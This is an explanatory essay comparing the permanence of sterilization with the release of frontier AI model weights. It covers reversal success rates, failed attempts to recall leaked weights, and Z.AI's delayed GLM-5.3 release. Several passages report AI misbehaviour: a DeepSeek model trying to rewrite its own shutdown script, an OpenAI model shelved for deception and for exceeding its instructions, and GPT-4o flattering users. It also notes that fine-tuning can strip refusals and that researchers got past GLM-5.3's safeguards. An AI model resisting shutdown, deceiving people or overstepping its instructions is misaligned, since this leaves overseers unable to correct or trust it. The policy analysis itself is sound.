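# Irreversible decisions in medicine and AI: does the case of sterilization support a higher bar for releasing frontier model weights?

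## Sterilization, weight release and the argument that links them

Sterilization, also called permanent contraception, is surgery to end a person's fertility for good. Because it is hard to undo, doctors treat the decision with more caution than they give to methods a patient can simply stop using. AI developers face a similar decision when they consider publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer cannot get them back. Some researchers, and at least one large developer, therefore hold that releasing weights should meet a stricter condition than providing access to the same model on the developer's own servers. Whether medical practice supports that view depends on how alike the two decisions are beyond being hard to reverse. The answer matters most for frontier models, those at or near the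 highest capability reached so far, overall or in one risk area such as hacking.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison, though writers on AI policy have made others. In *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 post on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, recalls once wanting something like drug approval for software. Buytaert now prefers an approach like car regulation, because regulators approve a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. But a regulator can pull a drug from the market, and a manufacturer can recall a car. Sterilization is closer to weight release on that one point, since its permanence is the stated reason doctors counsel patients about it differently.

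### Sterilization and reversible contraception

In a woman, the surgeon blocks or removes the fallopian tubes, so that eggs cannot travel to the uterus and sperm cannot reach them. In a man, the doctor performs a vasectomy, which clips, cuts or burns closed the vas deferens, the duct that carries sperm. KFF's *Sterilization or Permanent Contraception as a Family Planning Method* (2025), a fact sheet from a US health-policy organisation, reports that one in four American women aged 18 to 64 and 11% of men reported a sterilization in a 2024 survey. Part of the appeal is that sterilization is permanent, so the patient goes through it once and typically needs no long-term follow-up.

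The effect of reversible contraception ends when the user stops using it or has it removed. Reversible methods include pills, condoms and two long-acting options: intrauterine devices, which sit in the uterus, and implants, which sit under the skin. The long-acting methods are the natural alternatives to surgery because they also work without daily effort.

Surgeons can sometimes reverse a sterilization. *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization* (Salehjawich, Günther and colleagues, 2022) describes how a surgeon opens the blocked ends of each fallopian tube, stitches them together and passes dye through to check that the channel is clear. Sterilization with a clip or ring destroys less tissue than sterilization with an electric current, so it leaves more of the tube to rejoin. If the tubes were removed, there is nothing to rejoin, and *Economic evaluation of sterilization reversal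 in infertility treatment* lists assisted reproduction, such as IVF, as the only remaining route to pregnancy. Removal is becoming the standard operation because it lowers the risk of ovarian and tubal cancer, so female sterilization is getting harder to reverse even if techniques for rejoining tubes improve.

Doctors still counsel patients to regard the operation as permanent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in *U.S. Selected Practice Recommendations for Contraceptive Use, 2024*, describes tubal surgery and vasectomy as "intended to be irreversible" and advises clinicians to discuss their permanence and the highly effective long-acting alternatives. Reversal is costly and invasive, insurers typically do not pay for it, and it may not work. Patients also tend to overrate reversal. *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women*, the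 report of a randomized trial, cites a study of women who had already had the operation, in which nearly half wrongly believed that surgery could easily restore their fertility. More than a third thought that the tubes would grow back together or unblock themselves within a few years, and a quarter did not know that some reversible methods work equally well.

Those mistakes have consequences. Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues found in *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* that about one in five American patients later want a reversal and very few obtain one. No doctor can promise a patient beforehand that she would be among the few who do, so it is safest to assume that sterilization is permanent, even though it can sometimes be reversed.

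### What a developer keeps and gives up

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, defines weights as the numerical parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training produces the weights, and for leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review to which more than 100 experts contributed. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given enough computing power, and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to write up medical notes, but it can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

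Under hosted access, the model stays on servers that its developer controls, and people use it through a website, app or programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many people loosely call this "open source", though most such releases leave out the training data and training code. There are also arrangements in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, from fully closed to fully open. One is staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and decides at each step whether to continue. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months.

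For a comparison with surgery, the useful thing to ask about each arrangement is what the developer can still do the day after.

A developer that hosts its model can monitor how it is used, because requests pass through its servers and it can tie them to accounts. After an open release, the developer loses this ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that the developer then cannot trace a particular misuse to its source. A host can also patch a flaw for every user at once. A developer that has released the weights can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to adopt it.

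Restriction works in the same way. A host can filter requests and answers, limit their volume and close accounts, but these controls run on the server, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. The controls can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) reports that Concordia AI tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in late 2026 and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

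A host can withdraw a model by switching it off, but released weights "cannot be recalled", Bengio and colleagues write. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can therefore move from hosting alone to publishing the weights, but cannot move back. Hosted access stays reversible only while the developer keeps the weights secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service ahead of a planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

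Developers still have serious reasons to publish weights. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits into four groups: outside scrutiny of the model, easier AI research, wider adoption and innovation, and a broader spread of power. Bengio and colleagues give examples. People who could never pay to train a leading model can adapt one to a minority language or to legal drafting, and a user with sensitive data can run the model on a private machine without sharing the data. More researchers can also look for flaws, though they may not find them.

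Some of these benefits exist because the developer has lost control. Companies that host their models often retire old versions, and researchers pointed out in an interview with Princeton Engineering (2024) that nobody can then reproduce studies that relied on them. A downloaded copy avoids this problem. Permanence is part of what recipients of open weights want, as it is for many sterilization patients, and no reversible substitute can provide it.

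Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk. But in that report, Bengio and colleagues limit the point to models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and even then they say it depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. It is uncertain whether frontier models fall within that limit.

### Five premises

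Published arguments for caution mostly go straight from irreversibility to a demand for care. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) is an early statement of the starting point, that open release is irreversible and the developer gives up exclusive control over later use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) moves from there to rigorous cost-benefit analysis and thorough testing before release, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) to the greater importance of everything a developer does beforehand. These conclusions are sensible, but irreversibility cannot carry them alone. People do irreversible things every day without special precautions. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

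1. The act cannot be undone.
2. Knowledge of its effects will improve.
3. A reversible option keeps most of the benefit.
4. Waiting costs less than the knowledge is worth.
5. The decider's restraint changes the outcome.

If all five hold, the decider should set a higher bar for the irreversible act than for its reversible alternative, and should choose the alternative until the irreversible act meets that bar.

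The first premise is truer of weight release than of sterilization, the case meant to support the argument. Surgery restores fertility in some sterilized patients, but developers have no comparable way to recall weights that strangers have already copied.

The second premise gives waiting a purpose. A patient may learn something about her own life, and a relationship with a new partner is the most common reason for wanting a reversal, according to Salehjawich and colleagues. A developer may learn what its model can do, which can take a while because improvements made after release sometimes make a model much more capable than its first safety tests showed. If nobody would learn anything more, the decider would just weigh expected benefit against expected harm, and permanence would count only because it makes the harm last longer. That could still be enough to decide against release. If a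 model would clearly help people build weapons of mass destruction, the case for keeping its weights private does not need the premises about learning and delay.

For the third premise, the obvious candidates are a long-acting contraceptive in medicine and hosted access in AI. Either may lack something the decider values, such as never having to think about contraception again or being able to run a model offline.

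The fourth premise relies on what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. This has to be weighed against the drawbacks of delay, which can also be permanent. A woman who waits for surgery may have a child she did not intend to have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of release decisions, allows for one-time losses under restricted access as well, for instance if someone compromises the provider or a government captures it. The model's baseline sets those losses at zero for controlled access but above zero for open weights, because nobody can recall released weights. Commey varies this assumption in later runs.

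The two cases look least alike on the fifth premise. A patient who decides against sterilization remains fertile, whatever other patients do. If a developer keeps its weights private, a competitor may still publish a similar model a few months later, so the relevant risk is the marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a comparable one. Skilled attackers may steal weights or use a foreign release, while the people defending small organisations often cannot. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced adversaries need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. Commey chose these figures as inputs rather than measuring them, but they show how withholding a model could delay defenders more than well-resourced adversaries.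 It delays casual wrongdoers most, because they have few substitutes.

### Four meanings of a higher bar

A higher bar is a stricter condition for going ahead. It can require stronger evidence, lower risk, more approvals or a longer wait, and someone can accept one of these requirements without accepting the others.

Requiring stronger evidence means that the decider must find out more before acting. DeepSeek adopted a rule of this kind on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the company will test every model it plans to publish for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will run these tests without the guardrails of its hosted service, because users who download the weights will not have those protections.

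A decision-maker can also accept less danger without requiring more evidence. For models that match or exceed the frontier in a risk area, DeepSeek will publish weights only if it finds a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the outcomes it has deemed unacceptable. Until 1969, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) endorsed a cruder cut-off, under which a woman could have an elective sterilization only if her age multiplied by her number of children came to at least 120. A 30-year-old, for example, needed four children.

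DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to release its weights, so approval for the first does not carry over to the second. An ethics committee of at least seven members must also approve the release of weights for any model that equals or beats the strongest open-weight model in a risk area. This means more people must agree to a release, but the committee could still apply either a lax or a strict standard.

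Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, has the best-known longer wait. Patients must sign a consent form at least 30 days before sterilization, with exceptions for premature delivery and emergency abdominal surgery. Regulators introduced the wait in response to a history of coerced sterilization among poor women, women with disabilities, women of colour and prisoners, not simply to give patients time to think about permanence. A rule against coercion does not automatically carry over to a company deciding about its own product. The wait also burdens publicly insured women but not privately insured women. ACOG's *Permanent Contraception* (2024) affirms every patient's right to unimpeded access and acknowledges that it is unclear how to write rules that prevent coercion without also obstructing people who want the operation.

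Any of the four conditions can also apply to the person who wants to stop the act. Buytaert thinks irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting open weights but still puts the burden of proof on the government. Before blocking a release, officials would need clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

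## Find out how far the decision can be undone

Doctors can give a patient rough odds of regaining her fertility, because researchers have followed thousands of women through reversal surgery. The odds depend heavily on her age and on what the first surgeon did to her tubes. AI developers have much less evidence, only a handful of cases in which a company tried to take back weights that it had published or that had leaked.

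### Reversing female sterilization

Most studies of reversal are small, with a median of 44 patients. The largest clinical one, *Effectiveness of bilateral tubotubal anastomosis in a large outpatient population* (Berger, Thorp and Weaver, 2016), followed 6,692 women aged 20 to 51 who had both tubes rejoined at an outpatient centre in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, between January 2000 and June 2013. By the end of 2014, 69% had reported a pregnancy and 35% at least one live birth.

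The second figure matters more to someone who wants a child. Part of the gap between the two is biological. Of the 7,275 pregnancies the women reported, 34% ended in miscarriage and 13% were ectopic, meaning the embryo implanted outside the uterus, usually in a fallopian tube. An ectopic pregnancy almost never produces a baby and can endanger the woman's life. The ectopic figure is probably too high because it includes suspected cases that nobody confirmed.

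The rest of the gap comes from how Berger and colleagues counted births. When follow-up ended, 598 women were pregnant and had not yet given birth since the reversal. If all of them gave birth, the share with a birth would rise from 35% to about 44%. Nurses also stopped contacting patients after the first year and relied on them to report later births, so the researchers probably missed some.

That adjustment brings the result close to the best pooled estimate. *Microsurgical anastomosis of the fallopian tubes after tubal ligation* (Sastre, Mínguez and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies covering 14,113 patients and found that 65.3% became pregnant and 42.6% had at least one live birth. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because 10,719 of the patients came from one earlier review, which was published a year after the Chapel Hill study and so may include many of the same women.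 None of the 22 studies was a randomised trial, and their birth rates ranged from 18.6% in a study of 59 women to 58.3% in a study of 12. In Quebec insurance records, which Berger and colleagues cite as a comparison, 48% of 4,369 women had a delivery after a reversal.

An average of around 40% is of limited use to any one patient because the Chapel Hill results vary with age at reversal and method of sterilization. The table gives the percentage of women with at least one recorded live birth.

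| Original method | Under 30 | 30–34 | 35–39 | 40 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings or clips | 63% | 56% | 47% | 17% |
| Tying and cutting | 41% | 38% | 29% | 12% |
| Electric current | 35% | 35% | 24% | 8% |

The highest birth rate, among women under 30 with rings or clips, is 167 births in 267 patients, or just under 63%. The lowest is one-eighth of that. These figures undercount births in the same way as the overall birth rate, and Berger and colleagues warn against using them as predictions until someone has confirmed the pattern in a second group of patients.

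Older women conceived less often after reversal surgery (38% of those aged 40 or more, against 82% of those under 30), and those who did conceive miscarried more often. This decline with age would have happened without sterilization, but it means that surgery can repair a woman's tubes without restoring the fertility she had when she was sterilized.

The surgeon's choice of sterilization method also affects how reversible the operation is, since an electric current leaves less tube to rejoin. After sterilization by current, 17% of pregnancies were ectopic, about twice the share after rings or clips.

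The effect of time alone is less clear. Sastre and colleagues report pregnancy rates of 68.3% for women sterilized less than five years earlier, 55.2% after five to nine years and 40% after ten or more. The figures for the two longer periods match those of a single study of 236 women. Women who wait longer are also older. Salehjawich and colleagues found four studies of the question, and three showed no link between the interval and the pregnancy rate.

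None of these percentages applies to a woman whose surgeon removed her tubes, because she has no segments left to rejoin. As removal becomes the standard operation, the published success rates will apply to fewer of the women who ask about reversal.

However, surgeons have reversed at least one method of sterilization that doctors considered irreversible. In hysteroscopic sterilization, a doctor blocks the fallopian tubes with devices inserted through the cervix. Salehjawich and colleagues class this method as irreversible, but Sastre and colleagues include a 2014 study of 70 women who had it reversed, of whom 44% became pregnant and 29% had a baby.

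All these studies include only women who reached the operating theatre for a reversal, and most women who want one never get that far. So the chance that a sterilized woman who changes her mind will have a child through reversal surgery is much lower than 40%.

### What IVF adds

IVF can lead to pregnancy without reversing the sterilization, because it does not need the fallopian tubes. A doctor collects eggs from the ovaries, fertilises them in a laboratory and places an embryo in the uterus. After a successful reversal, a couple can try to conceive every month and can have a second child without more treatment, while an IVF patient needs a new embryo transfer for each attempt.

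The costs are similar, at least in Spain, where Sastre and colleagues put one IVF cycle at €3,000 to €7,000 and a reversal at about €5,000. Reversal carries a higher risk of ectopic pregnancy, roughly 7% compared with 2% for IVF.

Nobody has settled whether surgery or IVF works better after sterilization. Sastre and colleagues conclude that surgery looks better for women over 35. They compare American IVF results, in which 7.9% of embryo transfers to women over 40 led to a live birth, with an estimated birth rate of 36.2% after surgery at about the same age. That estimate is doubtful. The studies they pooled did not report births by age, so they took the pregnancy rate for each age group and subtracted the same 16 percentage points for miscarriages and ectopic pregnancies, even though miscarriage becomes more common with age.

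Berger and colleagues recorded births directly. Of their 964 patients aged 40 or older, 115 (12%) had a baby. Even if every ongoing pregnancy in that group had produced a first birth, the figure would be about 20%. The comparison is also between the result of one embryo transfer and the result of months or years of trying after surgery.

Salehjawich and colleagues report the opposite advice, with surgery for women under 37 and IVF for older women. A randomised trial could settle the question, but Yossry, Aboulghar and colleagues (2006) found none in their review, *In vitro fertilisation versus tubal reanastomosis (sterilisation reversal) for subfertility*. They thought a future trial so unlikely that they closed the review to updates. A woman over 40 using her own eggs does not have good odds with either surgery or IVF.

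### Reversing a vasectomy

In men, the time since the vasectomy more clearly affects the chance of reversing it. The surgeon rejoins the cut ends of the vas deferens or, if a second blockage has formed closer to the testicle, connects the vas to the epididymis, the coiled tube where sperm mature. A second blockage becomes more likely with time, as pressure builds behind the first.

Urologists still quote success rates for vasectomy reversal that are more than thirty years old. *Results of 1,469 Microsurgical Vasectomy Reversals by the Vasovasostomy Study Group* (Belker et al., 1991) reported that sperm returned to the semen in 86% of men after a first reversal and that 52% of couples conceived. Both rates fell with time since the vasectomy, from 97% and 76% at less than three years to 88% and 53% at three to eight years, 79% and 44% at nine to fourteen, and 71% and 30% at fifteen or more.

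After vasectomy reversal, sperm returned to the semen much more often than the man's partner became pregnant. A urologist can count the operation as a success because the channel is open, even if the couple still have no child. Part of the difference arises because the partner has also grown older since the vasectomy.

### Attempts to take weights back

In the best-known case, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to a copy that anyone could download through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another. Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, which could remove material from their own sites but not from other people's computers. The BitTorrent copy kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions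 of the model on laptops. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Microsoft acted faster with WizardLM-2 but also failed to withdraw it. A Microsoft research team published the weights on 15 April 2024 and removed them within about a day, explaining that it had accidentally skipped a toxicity test the company required before release. Users had already downloaded the model under a licence that let them share it, and they soon reposted it on Hugging Face. Microsoft could still run the test, but it could not have recalled those copies if the model had failed.

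The delay was much longer with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway published this version of the image generator in October 2022 and deleted it from its Hugging Face page in late August 2024 without explaining why. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working until someone changed the link, and other users uploaded a copy to the same site. People who had saved the files could keep using them.

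Microsoft tried again to withdraw a model in 2025, this time because of misuse. In late August it published VibeVoice, a model that generates long conversations in realistic voices. In early September it disabled the project's code repository, writing that people had used the tool in ways that did not match its stated purpose. It also took down the weights of the larger version. Users had copied the code and the weights, and continued to distribute them.

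In the autumn of 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after a US senator complained that the model had invented allegations about her. This withdrew only the hosted version, and the published weights stayed online for anyone to download.

The companies took between a day and nearly two years to act, and none of them got the copies back. Removing a download page deters casual users and ends the developer's own part in spreading the model, but it does not reveal how many copies remain or who has them.

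These are weak tests of what a determined government could do, because none of the models was dangerous enough for a state to hunt down copies, and the companies mainly deleted pages and asked websites to cooperate. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Such controls might usefully make a dangerous model harder to obtain or use, but that falls far short of recalling it.

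Developers know when they decide to release weights that they can't undo it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model in the summer of 2025 for more safety tests. Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI published the model that August.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

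A few months earlier, OpenAI had shown how much easier it is to correct a mistake in a hosted model. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. According to *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

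The faulty GPT-4o update was live for longer than WizardLM-2 was on Microsoft's page, and it reached far more people. Yet nobody outside OpenAI can run the update unless someone has stolen its weights, while WizardLM-2 is still available for anyone to download.

A host can also undo a withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. It retired the model again in early 2026. According to Analytics Insight's *GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 No Longer Available on ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could still use it through the programming interface, so a host can withdraw a model from one service while keeping it available through another.

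The developer does not always decide. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to a statement from Anthropic quoted by Willison (2026). Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide the same day.

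That was a blunt measure, and customers who relied on the models lost them without warning. But it was temporary, and two weeks later the government told Anthropic it could redeploy Mythos. If Anthropic had already published the weights, it could have obeyed the order on its own servers, but anyone abroad with a copy could still have used the models.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had access to it, so this was not another withdrawal. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had seen what it considered high levels of deception, and the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

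News outlets disagreed about whether the decision was final. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. OpenAI then launched a different version. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. GPT-6.1 is therefore an example of a developer deciding not to act, like a patient who cancels an operation, and provides no evidence about how well a developer can undo a release.

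### The act, other people's access and the effects

Undoing a decision may mean reversing the act, withdrawing the access it gave other people, or reversing its effects. Medicine and AI differ in which of these are possible.

| | Sterilization | Hosted access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Surgeons can often reopen a blocked tube or vas, but cannot rejoin tubes that are gone | The developer can switch the model off or restore an earlier version | The developer can delete its own download page |
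| Other people's access | Nobody else gains any | Ends when the service ends, unless someone has stolen the weights | Continues through existing copies |
| The effects | Some patients have a child through reversal or IVF, but lost years do not return | Harm already done remains, but the service causes no more | Harm already done remains, and the copies can cause more |

In medicine, a patient can regain what a procedure took away without having the procedure reversed. A woman who has a baby through IVF may still have tubes that are blocked or missing. Reversal without a birth is also common, since most of the women in Chapel Hill had their tubes rejoined but had no recorded birth. A doctor who wants to know how reversible sterilization is should therefore count births, including those from IVF.

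The nearest equivalent to IVF in AI is a defence that works while the model is still in circulation. If criminals use a published model to find a flaw in a program, the program's maker can fix the flaw without recovering the weights. Whether a repair exists depends on the harm. Software companies can often issue a fix within days, but no one can reverse a death from a biological attack. So two models that are equally impossible to recall can differ greatly in how much of the damage people could repair.

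Sterilization has no counterpart to other people's access, which is also the biggest difference between published weights and a hosted model. Doctors tell patients to regard sterilization as permanent, even though about four in ten of those who have reversal surgery go on to have a child. No developer in the cases above recovered its weights. On this point, the medical comparison supports more caution about publishing weights than doctors show about sterilization, provided the possible harm is serious enough to matter.

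Hosting a model makes it easier to undo the release than to undo its effects. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within a day, but it could not take back the bad advice that people had already followed. Switching a model off helps most when harm builds up gradually and someone notices it early. If a single misuse could kill thousands of people, switching the model off afterwards would be too late to save them, so a developer should set a high bar for hosted access too.

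## Look for a reversible option that does the same job

Permanence counts most against sterilization when a reversible method prevents pregnancy just as well. A patient who chooses surgery in that case gives up the chance to change her mind without gaining extra protection, so she needs some other reason to choose it. Similarly, a developer can ask which benefits of publishing weights could also be available to users of a model that the developer can still switch off.

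### Surgery compared with IUDs and implants

*What Are the Chances You'll Get Pregnant After a Tubal Ligation?* (Fernandez, 2024), a news article from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has relied on older studies to advise that fewer than 1% of women become pregnant after tubal sterilization. *Pregnancy after Tubal Sterilization in the United States, 2002 to 2015* (Schwarz, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found a higher rate, using four waves of a national survey of women aged 15 to 44, including 4,184 who had had the operation. In the latest wave, from 2013 to 2015, an estimated 2.9% became pregnant within a year of surgery and 8.4% within ten years. Women who were younger at the time of surgery were more likely to conceive afterwards.

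Eleanor Bimla Schwarz, the study's first author, told Fernandez that women with an implant or an intrauterine device (IUD) are less likely to become pregnant than women who have had their tubes tied. O'Dwyer (2024), a family doctor commenting on the study, puts the failure rates of both methods below 1%.

That comparison is probably unfair to surgery. The 2.9% comes from women's own reports of what happened in ordinary life, while the low figures for long-acting methods traditionally come from clinical trials. It is safer to take both numbers from the same records. *Comparative Effectiveness and Safety of Intrauterine Contraception and Tubal Ligation* (Schwarz, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used claims to California's Medicaid programme to compare 23,965 women who had keyhole surgery on their tubes with 59,333 who had an IUD fitted.

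| | Tubal surgery | Hormonal IUD | Copper IUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies in the first year, per 100 woman-years | 2.64 | 2.40 | 2.99 |
| Infection within 30 days | 2.91% | 0.31% | 0.39% |
| Acute haemorrhage within 30 days | 0.80% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

The surgical patients were about six years older on average, and fertility falls with age, so the raw pregnancy rates overstate how well surgery works compared with IUDs. After the researchers adjusted for age, health and other differences, pregnancy was 28% less common with a hormonal IUD than after surgery. They found no clear difference between the copper IUD and surgery.

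These results cover only one year, and the researchers stopped counting when a woman had her IUD removed. The results therefore show only how well an IUD works while it is in place. A woman who has it removed and delays choosing another method is less protected than she would be after surgery. The study did not include implants.

Both studies also describe an operation that surgeons are moving away from. Only about 4% of the surgical patients in California had their tubes removed, and the national survey did not record which procedure a woman had. Pregnancy should be rarer after complete removal, because no tube is left to reopen. So for a woman choosing today, it is less certain than these figures suggest that an IUD works as well as surgery.

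Side effects can favour either choice. Between six and twelve months after the procedure, claims for pelvic pain were about 30% less common with either type of IUD than after surgery. But 35% of the surgical patients had made such claims in the two years before, compared with 15% of the IUD users, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for that difference. In the first three months, complaints about menstrual bleeding were 45% more common with a hormonal IUD than after surgery and 18% more common with a copper one. The excess was gone by the second half of the year. A woman who has already had a bad experience with an IUD may reasonably not want to wait to see whether side effects pass.

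Another reason to prefer surgery is that a woman with a long-acting device needs a clinician to replace or remove it, and she may have lost her insurance by then. Cancer risk is also lower after the tubes are removed. A woman with none of these reasons gains little by choosing surgery over a hormonal IUD.

### What each form of access keeps

No reversible option replaces open weights as closely as an IUD replaces tubal surgery. Developers do have several partial substitutes, and Tse and colleagues argue that developers should often ask which release channel is appropriate rather than whether to release at all.

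| | Outside testing | Research on the model's internals | Private local use | Cost to the user | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Through the interface only | No | No | Low, pay per use | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also covers adapted versions | Very little | No | Pay for training and use | Yes |
| Access for vetted researchers | Deep, but by few people | Yes, if they can work with the weights | No | Depends on the programme | Yes, if the weights stay on its servers |
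| Controlled download | Deep, by approved users | Yes | Yes, for approved users | High for large models | Only if every recipient cooperates |
| Staged release | Widens at each stage | From the stage that provides it | Once users can download | Changes with the stage | Until the first download |
| Open weights | By anyone | Yes | Yes | High for large models, unless another company hosts them | No |

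Hosted access can be cheaper than running a frontier model locally. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that the graphics processors needed to run DeepSeek's V3 model locally cost about $256,000, not including servers and electricity. DeepSeek's own hosted service charged $1.10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Small models can run on a personal computer, but private local use of frontier models mostly benefits institutions.

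Those institutions do lose something without local hosting, which gives them privacy, a version that stays the same and, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, unrestricted fine-tuning.

Hosted fine-tuning restores some of the freedom to adapt a model. The user uploads examples, and the developer trains an adapted version on its own servers. A company could still get a model adapted to its legal terminology, but it would have to give the developer its training data. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can override the guardrails of a hosted model too, but the developer can at least inspect the training data and close the account.

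Some safety research requires the weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the calculations inside a model, which an ordinary programming interface does not expose. A developer can let vetted researchers do this on machines it controls. Outside testing can then be as thorough as it would be with open weights, which anyone can study without permission. But it is not independent, because the developer chooses the researchers and might turn away those most likely to embarrass it.

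Controlled download gives approved users nearly all the benefits of open weights. Download sites already support it. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on Hugging Face, shows how a model's owner could check each request by hand before granting access. But Meta's LLaMA began as a controlled download, and its weights leaked. Controlled download is therefore better seen as a release that starts small than as a reversible alternative. Licence terms add only weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

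In a staged release, the developer offers these options one after another, as OpenAI did with successively larger versions of GPT-2. Users who need a local copy get nothing until a stage allows downloads, and after that the developer depends on the recipients to keep the weights secret.

### GLM-5.3 and its two weeks with security partners

Z.AI announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained the model to find software vulnerabilities, but the model card, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that the model's hacking skills "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for the previous version.

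Vetted security partners worked with the model in controlled settings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that paying customers could use a hosted version, with subscriptions from $18 a month. Z.AI reserved the most sensitive attack features for the partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

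Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement might restrain a few very large hosting companies, but it would not slow criminals.

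The delay was a minor loss for users. For two weeks they could not run the model privately or study its internals, but they could already use it for coding. Even after the release, few people could run it at home. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum at 217 GB and calls the hardware barrier brutal. Hugging Face still counted 410,074 downloads in one month, though one user or automated system can download a model many times. Users had also posted 37 compressed versions, which need less memory.

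The effect of the delay is harder to establish. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, write that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But Z.AI had announced a two-week delay at the start, and the weights appeared exactly fourteen days later. An evaluation done when the publication date is already set can lead to fixes, but it is much less likely to lead to a decision not to publish.

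GLM-5.3's safeguards remained weak despite any repairs Z.AI made. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing hosted models, so the comparison is not neutral. But anyone with enough hardware can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests, because the model's weights are public.

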